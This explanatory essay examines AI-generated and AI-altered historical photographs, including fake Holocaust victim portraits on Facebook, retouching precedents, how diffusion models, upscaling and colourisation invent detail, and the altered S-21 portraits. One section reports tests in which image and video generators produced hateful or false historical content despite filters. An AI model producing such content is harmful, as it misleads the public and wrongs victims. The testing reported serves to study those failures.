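# Synthetic archival photographs and the integrity of the historical record

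## What makes a photograph a historical record

A synthetic archival photograph is a picture that an AI model has generated or altered and that people present as, or easily mistake for, a photograph from the past. One that circulated on Facebook in 2025 shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle. The post identifies her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. An image generator made the picture, and no Holocaust victim fits the description, according to CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), an AFP news story. Some of the posts about her were still online in January 2026, when AFP returned to the subject in Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take*.

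A girl with almost the same name did die in the Holocaust. Yad Vashem's *Hanni Lore Hannelore Kaufmann*, an entry in the Israeli remembrance centre's database of victims, records her as born on 27 June 1930 in Sterkrade, in western Germany, and killed on 23 July 1943 in the Sobibor extermination camp. She had lived in Duisburg and later in the Netherlands. Joods Monument's *Hanni Lore Kaufmann*, a page on a Dutch memorial site, cites a January 1943 notice in which the Arnhem police commissioner asked officers to find and detain the 12-year-old for moving house without permission. This was the usual wording for Jews who had gone into hiding. Nobody has shown that the makers of the Facebook post knew of her, and the similar name and matching age may be a coincidence.

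Still, a search for the invented girl now leads to a real child, and a reader who finds both can easily attach the invented girl's face, home town and camp to the real one. The picture on Facebook looks like a document, but it lacks the two things that let a historian use one: a camera that was at the scene and a record of where the print has been since.

### Why historians use photographs as evidence

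A photograph on film is a physical effect of the scene. Light from a face or a wall passes through the lens and alters silver salts in the film where it lands. Developer turns the altered salts into dark silver, which forms the negative, and light shining through the negative makes the print. If a soldier had worn a different cap, the print would show a different cap, whatever the photographer wanted or believed, whereas a painter can leave the cap out.

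A photograph also records things that nobody meant to record. NewseumED's online exhibit *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* includes a souvenir postcard of troops posing on a Petrograd avenue during the February Revolution of 1917. A jeweller's sign behind them reads "Watches, gold and silver". The sign is good evidence of how the street looked, partly because the photographer presumably did not set out to record it.

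Viewers rely on all this without thinking about it. The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the former camp, described an "implicit social contract" in which viewers trust that a photographer stood in a real place at a real moment. Its statement, republished by the British MP Chi Onwurah (2026), said the camp photographs "are not illustrations; they are evidence".

An unlabelled print proves only that some people once stood in front of a camera. To use it as evidence of a particular event, a historian has to connect it with a maker, a place and a date. That takes provenance, which is the documented origin, custody and ownership of a record, including any changes made to it. The documentation can be as simple as a stamp or label. The British designer David King spent forty years collecting Soviet photographs, and Tate, which now holds them, points to the hundreds of different stamps and labels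 on the backs of the prints as a sign of how many sources he drew on.

The chain of provenance often has gaps. The German Federal Archives hold a photograph of the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin, from the morning after the fire of 27 February 1933. It has a reference number, a place and a date, but in *Falsches Feuer* the historian Andreas Kötzing (2023) can credit it only to an unknown photographer. He still treats it as genuine. Provenance is a matter of degree, and a photograph whose place and date are secure can count as a historical record even if the photographer is unknown.

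### Authentic and true

Good provenance supports a record's authenticity, meaning that the record is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. The Society of American Archivists, in its dictionary entry *authenticity*, adds that this alone does not make the content reliable. Archivists usually presume that a record is authentic unless something gives them cause for doubt.

A propaganda photograph can be authentic even when its message is false. In 1936 the newspaper *Izvestia* printed on its front page a picture of Stalin with a six-year-old girl, Gelya Markizova, and it became a Soviet icon under the title "Friend of the Little Children". An original print is an authentic photograph of the two of them, but the message the newspaper attached to it was false. The next year the regime shot her father for allegedly plotting against Stalin, and her mother later died in circumstances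 that remain unclear. The familiar version also leaves someone out. According to NewseumED, the original shows a regional party secretary, M. I. Erbanov, smiling beside the girl, and the party later purged him.

Soviet army cameramen staged some of their scenes at Auschwitz. They arrived after the troops had liberated the camp, so they filmed some of the "liberation" scenes later. The Auschwitz museum still calls these pictures "important documents" of German crimes, according to AAP FactCheck's *Auschwitz survivor's comments misrepresented as Holocaust denial*. The survivor had said that those particular images were staged, and other people misrepresented her remark as Holocaust denial.

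Whether such a picture counts as authentic depends on the caption. The caption "the moment of liberation" would be false, while "scene that Soviet army cameramen staged in the camp after the liberation" would be true of the same negative. The archivists' dictionary quotes the information scientist Clifford Lynch as saying that a test of authenticity can check only a specific claim, such as whether a given person made the object, and cannot answer an open question about what the object is.

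Archivists use "authenticity" in more than one sense. Luciana Duranti distinguishes diplomatic authenticity, where a document follows the practice of its time and place and bears the right signature, from historical authenticity, where the events it attests really happened. The ordinary archival sense is close to her diplomatic one. In that sense, the staged Auschwitz scenes can be authentic if they are captioned honestly, but the picture of the girl on the tricycle cannot be if it is captioned as a photograph.

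### Assisted, modified, generated

AI can be involved in making or altering a picture to very different degrees. The Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), a US group that writes technical guidance for digital collections, proposed definitions in August 2026. They are in the glossary of *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft framework for libraries, archives and museums, open for public comment.

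A picture is *AI-assisted* when AI supports a human-directed process and "does not intentionally create, remove, replace, or substantially alter" meaningful content. For example, a scan is AI-assisted if an archive uses AI to reduce its noise.

A photograph is *AI-modified* when AI materially changes its content but an existing source remains the basis of the result. FADGI's example is generative fill, where software generates a patch for a damaged part of a photograph. Some Facebook pages have copied the Auschwitz museum's posts about real victims and replaced the portraits, which needed no repair, with AI-modified versions. The museum's spokesman, Pawel Sawicki, told AFP that one can see the original underneath, "but it's completely changed".

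An image is *AI-generated* when AI produces all or a substantial portion of its meaningful content from a prompt or other input. The Kaufmann portrait fits this definition. Sawicki also described a post in which a Polish victim had become an Asian man, and it is hard to say how much of the source must survive for an image to count as "modified".

The border between AI-assisted and AI-modified is the riskier one, because people cross it by accident. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Foto im US-Senat*, describes a picture of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis that a US senator displayed in the Senate. Someone had used AI to "sharpen" it, and an officer in the sharpened version has no head. Such software cannot recover detail that the camera never captured, so it fills in something plausible. FADGI's wording does not quite settle this case. The person who sharpened the picture probably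 did not *intend* to create content, which points to AI-assisted, but the content changed materially, which points to AI-modified. Historians should give more weight to the material change, because the missing head is an error regardless of intent.

These definitions depend on how a picture was made, regardless of how it is presented. An AI-generated illustration need not deceive anyone if it is clearly labeled.

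### False pictures before AI

People faked historical photographs long before they had computers. Someone issued a second version of the Petrograd postcard in 1917, the same year as the first. In the second version, the jeweller's sign reads "Struggle for your rights", and the soldiers' flag, barely legible in the first, carries a call to end the monarchy.

Under Stalin, retouching became routine. Party workers used airbrushes, ink and scalpels to remove people from the state's photographs after the regime had arrested or killed them. One picture in King's collection shows Stalin with nine other delegates at a party conference in April 1925. A reproduction from 1939 shows only three of the nine. Another photograph, from April 1937, shows Stalin walking along the Moscow–Volga canal beside Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the secret police during the Great Purge. After Yezhov was executed in 1940, a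 retoucher replaced him with canal water.

King could expose these fakes because the forgers did not control every copy. In the 1920s and 1930s the Communist International, Moscow's organisation of foreign communist parties, had sent large numbers of photographs and magazines to Western countries, and it could not recall them when the people in them fell from favour. King found this unwanted material decades later in second-hand bookshops and news agency archives. He published the undoctored pictures beside the Soviet versions in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997).

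The Reichstag fire is a less sinister case but in some ways a more worrying one, because careful newspapers were among those that spread the false pictures. Very few photographs from the night of the fire show the building burning, and editors want pictures that do. Kötzing traces two that have been used instead. An unknown retoucher made one by painting flames above the dome in a photograph taken the next morning, when the fire was already out. The other comes from *Der Teufelskreis*, a 1955 feature film by the East German studio DEFA, whose crew built a scale model of the Reichstag and set it on fire.

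DEFA itself probably put the second picture into circulation. Half a year later, a DEFA documentary mixed the shots of the burning model with real archive footage without telling viewers which was which, and the studio sold the film to almost 50 countries. The British director Paul Rotha reused the shots in a 1961 documentary about Hitler. West German schoolbooks printed the picture in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* put it on its cover in March 2023. When Kötzing asked the agencies that sell the picture how they had acquired it, they could not give him a clear answer.

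The real fire was mostly confined to the plenary chamber, with flames and smoke coming out of the dome, but in the film every window burns. Books and articles still often say the whole building was in flames or even burnt to its foundations. Kötzing thinks the film may be partly responsible because these errors match what it shows, though he cannot prove it.

### What image generators change

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a very large collection of captioned pictures and spoil each with random noise, by a different amount each time:

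noisy picture = *a* × picture + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

The picture is almost intact when *a* is close to 1 and only static when *a* is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The training program measures the squared error of that estimate and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and a user's text prompt. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and these steps repeat for some tens of rounds until the picture is clear. In each round, the software commonly runs the network a second time without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, which makes the picture match the prompt more closely. Starting from different noise with the same prompt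 produces a different picture of a girl on a tricycle.

Nothing in this process depends on light from the scene the picture seems to show. The network has learned how pictures with certain captions tend to look, including the grain and faded tones of old photographs. A model sometimes reproduces a training picture closely, but the result is usually not based on any single photograph.

The first consequence is that faking a picture takes much less work. DEFA needed a model building, a film crew and a fire, and Soviet retouchers had to work on one picture at a time. A generated picture takes a sentence of text and perhaps a minute. Fakes that would have earned too little to justify an afternoon of retouching are now worth making, and the trade in fake Holocaust pictures on Facebook depends on them.

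AI-generated images cost little to make, so people can post them in large numbers. Iris Groschek, a historian at memorial sites in Hamburg, told AFP that some online sites were posting AI-generated Holocaust content once a minute. In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin describes 100 fake concentration camp posts that he collected for the Neuengamme camp memorial. Sixty Facebook accounts had published them between 1 June and 7 August 2026. Half were still images and half were videos. The median post had 115 likes, the most successful had 2,307, and none had gone viral. Possin concludes that the reach of any one account matters less than the mass of material, which grows by the hour. He found the posts by searching and by following Facebook's suggestions, so the figures may not hold for the platform as a whole. But they do suggest a different kind of damage from that of the two Reichstag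 pictures, which became famous through decades of reuse. Thousands of forgettable images can crowd genuine photographs out of view, and the Auschwitz Memorial says this is already happening to people who search Facebook for "Auschwitz".

The remaining change, that a generated picture has no original, matters most for historians' methods. King could compare the full 1925 group photograph with the version from which people had been removed. The photograph of the Reichstag taken the morning after the fire survives without the painted flames, and researchers could trace even the burning model to a film, its director and its year. The picture of the girl on the tricycle has no earlier print, so AFP had to test the caption by comparing the name, city and camp with records of victims. This worked because the post was specific, but the lists of victims are incomplete, so a missing entry is weaker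 proof than an undoctored negative.

A post with fewer details is harder to check. Another fake that AFP described shows an emaciated, apparently blind man standing in the snow at the Flossenbürg camp, but he is not named, so nobody can look him up. King's side-by-side comparison still works for AI-modified pictures, as long as someone has kept the source and recognises it. The Auschwitz museum caught the altered portraits of the camp's victims this way.

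## How AI invents old photographs and alters real ones

An image generator asked for "a person listening to music in the 1930s" will usually produce a black-and-white picture, even though the user didn't request one. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) measured how often this happens in *Synthetic History*. They combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods between the 17th and the 21st century and had three openly available diffusion models make ten pictures for each combination, 30,000 in all. A classifier sorted the pictures by style. Between 73 and 82 percent of each model's pictures for the 1910s came out as monochrome photographs, as did between 73 and 79 percent for the 1930s. For the 1970s, two of the three models mostly produced colour photographs, and for the 17th century all three mostly produced paintings or engravings.

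The models seem to associate each period with the kind of picture that survives from it. They learn only from captioned pictures, and most photographs from the 1930s were monochrome.

### How old age gets into a new picture

Suppose a digitised archive holds a scan captioned "farm family, Oklahoma, 1936". Besides the family, the scan shows film grain, a narrow range of greys, corners blurred by the lens, a crease across the print and a particular cut of collar. During training, the network has to estimate the noise in every pixel, and it cannot do that well for this scan without predicting the crease and the grain as well as the faces. Training does not separate what was in Oklahoma from what the camera added or what somebody later did to the print. All these features tend to occur with "1936", so a prompt with that date, or perhaps just with that sort of collar, produces the others too.

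Two specialists at Columbia University, Elcott and Trombley (2024), in *Generative Style*, took the imitation much further. They collected about a thousand photographs that Dorothea Lange took for the Farm Security Administration, the US agency that documented rural life during the Depression, and used them to adapt Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. Their method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base model's numbers alone and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of numbers, the adapted model uses

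*W* + *s* × *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables with far fewer entries than *W*, and *s* sets the strength of the correction.

Elcott and Trombley then typed "a photo of a farmer by Dorothea Lange". One result showed a farmer in a frayed hat, with a visible film edge, a mat around the picture and overexposure along the bottom. Another seemed to be mounted on the dark-brown card used in the Library of Congress files, with faint type at the top. The prompt included none of these details. Without the correction, the same model produced what they describe as a generic Depression farmer.

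They made a second adaptation from more than 1,400 photographs by Gordon Parks and raised its strength in steps of ten percent. As the strength increased, the images lost their perfect exposure and magazine colours and became grainy and unevenly exposed. The viewpoint also dropped, until a construction worker who had been level with the camera stood high against the sky. Parks often photographed people from below, though he did not discuss this in his own book on portraits from those years. So the method can pick up a photographer's habits as well as the look of the film.

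Elcott and Trombley, who made the images, call them nearly indistinguishable from the originals. They printed four alongside two real Lange photographs and invited readers to tell them apart, but they did not record how well readers did, so the claim rests on Elcott and Trombley's own judgement.

Image generators reproduce the look of old photographs more reliably than the objects of the period. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found headphones in generated images of the 18th century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. To find such errors, they had a language model list the anachronisms that each prompt might produce, and a panel of three models then voted on whether each one was visible. Swedish researchers found similar errors when they asked Stable Diffusion for scenes from Scandinavia in 1936. According to Malmö University's *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images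 when portraying the past*, the prompt "women talking on the phone" produced convincing black-and-white pictures of women in period clothes, some of them holding mobile phones. Fredrik Mohammadi Norén, one of the researchers, blames training data in which recent decades and mobile phones dominate.

These tests used models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer generators probably make fewer such errors. The link between period and style may be harder to remove. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tried to remove it in one model with prompts that asked for photorealism and discouraged monochrome. With those prompts, the most common result for the 1930s was a painting rather than a photograph.

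### Why the pictures drift towards icons

Training lowers a network's average error over all its examples. Unless engineers remove the copies, a photograph that appears on ten thousand web pages counts ten thousand times as much in that average as one that appears on a single archive page. In *Unreliable Past*, the artist and theorist Lev Manovich writes that neural networks learn frequent patterns and ignore infrequent ones. The software also gives extra weight to the prompt when it generates an image, which makes unusual results even rarer.

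Developers also filter training images for beauty. Roland Meyer's *“Platform Realism”. AI Image Synthesis and the Rise of Generic Visual Content* describes how the makers of one large training collection had a network score pictures for visual appeal. Many of the ratings used to train that network came from a fairly small group of people, mostly men in the United States and Europe. Generators trained on the high-scoring pictures will tend towards balanced composition and flattering light, which a hurried, badly framed snapshot from 1944 lacks.

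In *AI-generated Holocaust images pose a new threat to historical truth*, a January 2026 essay in Ynet, the media scholar Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann analyzes an AI-generated picture he found on a Facebook page called "Threads of Time". It shows a nurse carrying a smiling girl between two barbed-wire fences while the women behind her look into the camera. The caption places the scene in Ravensbrück, the women's camp north of Berlin, but the elements of the picture resemble famous images from Auschwitz: a film of Soviet nurses leading children between barbed-wire fences, prisoners staring into Soviet cameras, and women arriving at the camp, from the album of photographs that SS men took in 1944.

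Very few photographs of Ravensbrück survive. An SS album from 1940 and 1941 holds 92, and they show a place quite different from the one in the picture. Ebbrecht-Hartmann did not have the prompt or the file's history. He inferred from the picture's polish, and from similar posts by the same account, that AI had made it. If he is right, the generator had very little training data on Ravensbrück, the camp named in the caption, and a great deal on the best-known camp. Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023), in *Shall androids dream of genocides?*, had already asked whether a shortage of training data on mass atrocities would distort what AI produces about them.

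AI-generated images reproduce a general atmosphere more often than specific details. Possin found barbed wire or fences in 69 of the 100 Facebook posts about concentration camps that he examined, but the slogan "Arbeit macht frei", one of the best-known details of the camps, in only six.

### Archival realism, photorealism and hyperrealism

Fake historical pictures do not all imitate the same thing. Possin used a classification that Ebbrecht-Hartmann had worked out, with three realistic styles:

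| Style | What it imitates | Share of Possin's 100 posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archival realism | An old print, with grain, frayed corners, black borders and haphazard framing | 9 percent |
| Photorealism | A competent press photograph that a newspaper could have printed | 49 percent |
| Hyperrealism | A feature film, with extreme sharpness, dramatic lighting and heightened emotion | 38 percent |

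The remaining 4 percent were in an art style, such as collage.

The figure for archival realism is lower than a casual viewer would expect. Possin used that label only where a picture clearly simulated wear or poor quality, and he admits the styles overlap. Sixty-one of the posts were black and white and another seven were sepia, so most looked old in some way. Still images tended towards photorealism and videos towards hyperrealism.

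Archival realism is probably the most useful style for a careful forger, because simulated damage can hide mistakes. A viewer who would be suspicious of a smeared hand in a sharp picture will blame it on age in a scratched one. Hyperrealistic pictures don't have this damage to hide mistakes, and no camera in 1944 could have produced them, but viewers whose idea of the war comes from feature films may not find that odd.

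Asking an image generator for colour does not remove the period look. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić recount that when the media scholar Fabian Offert tried in 2023 to generate colour pictures of fascist parades in the 1930s, the results kept looking like early Kodachrome film or colourised black-and-white photographs.

### Meyer's account of the generic past

Meyer, who teaches in Zurich, has the most developed theory of what generators do to pictures of the past. He starts from their commercial purpose, for which companies tune them until their pictures match the prompt, look coherent and resemble pictures customers already know. The results are predictions about the past, or "plausible guesses on what could have been".

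The training material for those guesses mixes documents with fiction. The artist Boris Eldagsen won a photography prize in 2023 with an AI-generated picture in what he called the "visual language of the 1940s", then withdrew it from the competition. Meyer points out that this language may come from documentary photographs, but also from film noir, Hollywood films of the 1980s, album covers and video games set in the period. A generator does not distinguish between these sources. Meyer borrows the literary theorist Fredric Jameson's word "pastness" to describe the result, a plausible period feeling that refers to no documented event.

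In Inside IT's *DSI Insights* (2026), Meyer also argues that people who are used to seeing pictures of everything now treat a missing historical picture as a gap to fill. A German travelling exhibition, *Versäumte Bilder* ("missed pictures"), did this with good intentions, using AI to show scenes from the lives of women scientists that nobody had photographed. One of them was Elisabeth Schiemann, a botanist who resisted the Nazis and became a professor only at 65. The AI pictures of her youth hardly resemble the few real photographs and show a generic, pretty young woman dancing through a Berlin street. Critics said this made the real scientists invisible a second time. Meyer considers the absence of photographs historical evidence, because people can ask why nobody took them, and an invented picture makes it easy to forget that question.

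The Swedish study also supports him, with different evidence. Authentic photographs of the writer Karen Blixen on safari include some of her shooting a lion, but Stable Diffusion produced an image of a passive woman leaning against a car.

But Meyer goes too far when he calls AI images "inherently generic". Elcott and Trombley agree with him about the commercial products, yet they got very specific images from a thousand public-domain scans and a small correction to an open model. AI images of the past are generic when people put in no effort, as with most of the fakes on Facebook. A determined forger can do better with material from a well-digitised archive.

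### What generators refuse to make

In April 2025, AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking arm of Australia's national news agency, tested several of the most popular free image generators. Wise (2025), in *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology*, reports that text prompts produced, within seconds, realistic historical pictures of Adolf Hitler and Winston Churchill in a warm embrace. The testers also generated images of Volodymyr Zelenskiy sharing a joke with Vladimir Putin. Wise mentions no refusals, but does not name the generators or say how many prompts were used. The test shows that such pictures were easy to make, but not how often a generator would have refused.

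AI models did have some safeguards. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs a research group on digital Holocaust memory, told Wise that many models block terms such as "Hitler" or "Holocaust". In 2023 Makhortykh and colleagues noted that the image generator Midjourney kept a list of banned prompts. An earlier test in GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* found that Midjourney would generate German soldiers from different wars, but without swastikas.

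Filters for hateful content look for offensive words and symbols. The image of Hitler and Churchill embracing is objectionable mainly because the embrace never happened, and these filters do not check whether an event took place. Removing the swastikas can make matters worse, because the resulting picture hides the Wehrmacht's ties to Nazism.

Later tests have looked at related problems. In late 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 prompts for antisemitic and extremist content on four video generators, including Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora. Some of the content was historical, such as conspiracy scenes about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The generators produced the content in at least 40 percent of tests, according to Ynet's *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*. *Evaluation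 of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* (2026) covered ten leading still-image generators and two video generators, but its prompts concerned public health, for example pictures promoting solariums as safe. There seems to be no comparable published test of still pictures of invented atrocities or historical events, so nobody can give a current refusal rate for them.

Thirteen of the 50 concentration camp videos that Possin collected in the summer of 2026 carried a watermark, which is indirect evidence that commercial services were still producing such scenes. A company's refusal to generate them matters less when the model is open, because anyone with a suitable computer can run Stable Diffusion at home, where no company can block the request.

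Stricter filters would also have a drawback. Richardson-Walden worries that AI could become a main source of information and block images of the Holocaust while illustrating every other event. "We risk making the Holocaust invisible," she told Wise.

### Enlarging a face

Restoration software can enlarge a real photograph, repair the faces, colour it and make it move. Each step adds something that the camera did not record.

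Take a black-and-white face that is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, roughly what one might get by cropping a head from a scanned school photograph, and enlarge it to 512 by 512. The small picture holds 32 × 32 = 1,024 measured brightness values, and the large one needs 512 × 512 = 262,144. The source therefore supplies

1,024 / 262,144 = 1/256, or about 0.4 percent

as many values as the output has.

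If the small picture is a shrunken copy of a sharp one, each of its 1,024 pixels is the average of a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the sharp one. That gives 1,024 equations for 262,144 unknowns, which leaves 261,120 independent ways to change the large picture without changing the small one. Different blocks can therefore shrink to the same pixel. For example, if a pixel in the small picture has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, all 256 pixels in its block could be 120, which looks like a smooth cheek, or half could be 60 and half 180, which looks like the edge of a scar or the rim of a pair of glasses.

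Less than 99.6 percent of the enlarged face may be wrong, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar and faces have a great deal in common. The small picture keeps the outline of the head, the darkness of the hair and the direction of the light, but it mostly loses the details people use to recognise someone, such as the shape of the eyelids, the set of the mouth and any small marks.

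The guessing is easy to see in a well-known method, *PULSE* (2020), which starts from a random face in a face generator and adjusts it until, once shrunk, it matches the small original. Starting from a different face leads to a different result that matches about as well. The software can also vary the fine details indefinitely without spoiling the match. *Overparameterization Improves StyleGAN Inversion* (2022) repeats the experiment with 16-fold shrinking, the same factor as going from 512 to 32 pixels per side, and calls the problem "underconstrained".

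PULSE's search sometimes fails to find a face. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) tested PULSE on 30,000 celebrity portraits that had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Even with the number of search steps doubled, it returned no face for 7,908 of them, about 26 percent. Some groups of similar portraits were almost entirely missing from the output, which suggests that the face generator had trouble producing people with certain appearances.

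Current software produces smoother results than PULSE did in 2020 and rarely fails to return a face. This is better for customers but arguably worse for historians. A low-resolution photograph still matches many possible faces, and a program that always returns one gives no warning when it has little detail to work from.

Details that software adds to a photograph by guessing can still be accurate. Meyer recounts how a Reddit user photographed a blurred picture of the Moon with a Samsung phone, and the phone added crisp craters that the picture did not show. The Moon always turns nearly the same side to the Earth, so software trained on earlier pictures of it can fill in the craters fairly well. Software has no such pictures to draw on for an unnamed prisoner who was photographed only once.

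### Repairing, colouring and animating

Face-restoration software usually finds each face in a photograph, has a network redraw it and blends the new face back in. Developers train these networks on pairs of clear portraits and copies that they have blurred, scratched or compressed, so that the network learns to reconstruct the clear version. When the network restores a damaged print, it keeps the position of the head and the broad shading from the source, but fills in eyelashes, teeth, skin texture and anything the damage hid, based on what it learned from other people's faces.

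The network can also remove real features along with damage. PULSE removes noise without being instructed to, because it can return only realistic faces, and those do not include the noise. This is what the owner wants when the negative is scratched. But a scar, a blind eye or cheeks hollow from hunger are also uncommon in training portraits, and the same process may smooth them away, even though they may be the most important thing in a photograph from a camp or a famine.

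Colouring is a separate guess. Black-and-white film turns the colour at each point into a single brightness. A common formula for converting a digital colour picture to grey is

grey = 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue

A red of strength 200 becomes a grey of 0.30 × 200 = 60, and a green of strength 102 becomes a grey of 0.59 × 102, which is also about 60. It is then impossible to work out from that pixel alone whether the original colour was the red or the green. Film makes this worse because emulsions vary in how they respond to colour. Some early films hardly registered red, so red lips came out almost black.

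Colouring software learns from colour photographs that its developers have turned grey. It does well with grass, sky and skin, because their shapes indicate their likely colours, though skin tones vary enough to cause errors. For a coat or a painted door, it picks a common colour. That choice can change the meaning of a photograph. In Nazi concentration camps, the colour of the triangle on a prisoner's uniform showed the reason for imprisonment: red for political prisoners, green for those the SS classed as criminals, pink for homosexual men. Software that colours a grey triangle therefore assigns the prisoner to a category without evidence.

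Animating a photograph adds the most invented material. An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames, and if it starts from a photograph, at most one of them shows what a camera recorded. The software invents the movement, the changes of expression and every surface that was turned away from the lens. Toby Axelrod's *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?* describes a 23-second clip that the World Jewish Congress released in June 2025 for an educational campaign. In it, Anne Frank sits at a desk, smiles, looks down and begins to write. Only one film of her is known to exist, and it does not show this scene. A relative of a survivor commented that it was incredible "that they can animate these photos", which suggests how easily viewers can take such a clip for an extension of the photograph.

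DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined a video that animates the 1945 photograph of US troops raising a flag on Iwo Jima. The camera moves towards the men and shows invented faces gazing into the distance. Most of the men's faces are hidden in the photograph, and in 2019 the US Marine Corps was still correcting its list of who they were.

An animation with speech can also make a historical person appear to say things they never said. Meyer describes clips in which Karl Marx lectures on surplus value, although Marx died twelve years before the Lumière brothers presented their film camera and projector in Paris. The account that posts the clips discloses that it uses AI, and the lectures mostly follow Marx's published views. Similar clips show Hannah Arendt. Real recordings of her exist, so a viewer has much less reason to suspect a clip of her than one of Marx.

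### The smiles added to the S-21 portraits

In April 2021, altered portraits of Khmer Rouge prisoners showed how much damage a small change can do. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, ran a prison known as S-21 in a former school in Phnom Penh. Of an estimated 20,000 prisoners, 12 survived, according to VOD, a Cambodian news outlet. Guards photographed prisoners when they arrived. A man who had worked on the portraits told a tribunal in 2016 that the negatives lay "in piles up to our knees" (Fortune, 2021). The site is now the Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum, which displays the portraits and has put them online.

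On 9 April VICE, a US media company, published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish colouriser, alongside a selection of the portraits in colour. Some of the prisoners were smiling. Loughrey said the women in particular had tended to smile, perhaps from nerves, because people try to be friendly with a captor. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) noted that readers could not tell from the article that anyone had added smiles digitally.

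The next day people began posting the originals beside Loughrey's versions. VOD checked the portraits against the museum's website and found that none of the women who smiled in his versions smiled in the originals, and only one man had anything like a smirk. The captions were also in doubt. One woman said that the man the article called Bora, a farmer, was her uncle Leang, who had taught in a primary school.

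VICE first added a note that the portraits "were modified beyond colorization", according to ABS-CBN's *‘We were suffering’: Cambodians slam photo-editing job on genocide victims*. It took the article down on 11 April and later said that the story had not met its editorial standards. Cambodia's culture ministry demanded the removal of the pictures and threatened legal action. It objected on the grounds of the victims' dignity, the reality of the country's history and the museum's rights as owner and custodian of the photographs. The Art Newspaper (2021) reported that Loughrey had taken the pictures from the museum's archive without permission, which may have broken a 2005 Cambodian archives law. The head of the Documentation Center of Cambodia, which collects evidence from the Khmer Rouge period, said that he had not given permission either and that his centre bans any edits to its photographs.

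Loughrey declined to speak to VOD. He reportedly told a journalist that some families had asked for the smiles and that feedback had been positive. Such requests would not explain why the article presented the smiles as something he had found in the photographs.

The American Historical Association's magazine reported that the visual historian Jordan Lloyd responded to the case by publishing a "Colorizer's Code of Conduct" on 22 April. The University of Washington's *SEAC-AES Statement about manipulated S-21 images* (2021) quoted the Cambodian filmmaker Rithy Panh, a survivor of the Khmer Rouge: "Years later, the forger asks him to smile."

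Nobody seems to have established what software Loughrey used. He may have made the smiles by hand, but software could already add them automatically. The phone app FaceApp had offered a smile filter since 2017, and Photoshop added a happiness slider in October 2020. Today an image editor with a built-in generator can make this change, or almost any other, from a short instruction.

### Why an altered portrait can mislead more than an invented one

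The picture of the invented girl on the tricycle fails as soon as someone looks her up, but the altered S-21 portraits would pass the same check. The prisoner and the prison existed, and a search of the museum's website brings up the same person in the same pose. Each detail a careful reader confirms makes the whole picture more believable, including the part that is false.

The film scholar Jaimie Baron writes that if someone can alter an archival document without leaving a trace, the history that people build on it becomes more fictional while the document keeps its "(false) epistemic authority". An altered picture has that authority because the original came from an archive, whereas an invented one can get it only from its style and caption.

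A small alteration can also reverse what a photograph is evidence of. The prisoners sat for these portraits under threat of torture, and their expressions are part of the record of that. Norng Chanphal, who survived S-21 as a child, told VOD that with such changes it might seem "that we were fine" in the prison. Viewers could get that impression without doubting that the prison existed. An invented picture of a smiling prisoner would also be false, but it would not change the face of a real person with a family.

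An altered photograph can pass as genuine only as long as nobody sees the original. The smiles Loughrey added stayed public for about a day, because the museum had put the original portraits online and relatives knew the faces. Most old photographs have no such protection. If a family owns a single print, runs a scan of it through restoration software and keeps only the restored version, there will be nothing left to compare it with.

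## Fake Holocaust photographs on Facebook and the money behind them

Unlike the altered S-21 portraits, which came from one colouriser and one publisher, fake Holocaust photographs on Facebook come from dozens of pages, and new images appear faster than anyone can check them. Many of the people who run these pages seem to have no particular interest in the Holocaust. They post about it because Facebook's owner, Meta, pays some users for popular posts, and sad stories about children do well.

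In May 2025 journalists at Newsru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site, noticed that several Facebook pages were posting short biographies of Holocaust victims, each with a flawless portrait. They shared the page names with Provereno, a Russian-language fact-checking outlet, whose investigation *Holocaust for Sale* (2025) remains the most detailed public account of the business behind these posts. Nobody has documented every stage for a single post, but Provereno's examples and later reporting together cover the process from a victim's name to a payout.

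### Where the names and faces come from

Page owners take many of the names from Yad Vashem's open database. When Provereno looked them up, it often found a real victim of that name, but the dates, places and circumstances of death in the Facebook posts were invented. Several posts, with different portraits, described a Bluma Kestenberg who was born in Kraków in 1928 and died in Auschwitz in 1943. The database has a Bluma Kestenberg born in 1909 and a Bluma Feiga Kestenberg born in 1889, neither of them in Kraków. Two other posts gave a girl called Alzbeta Neumannova different birth dates and birthplaces, although every victim of that name in the database died as an adult. The captions also include details that nobody can check, such as a boy's chess games with his grandfather.

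This pattern makes it somewhat more likely that the name of the invented Hannelore Kaufmann also came from the database.

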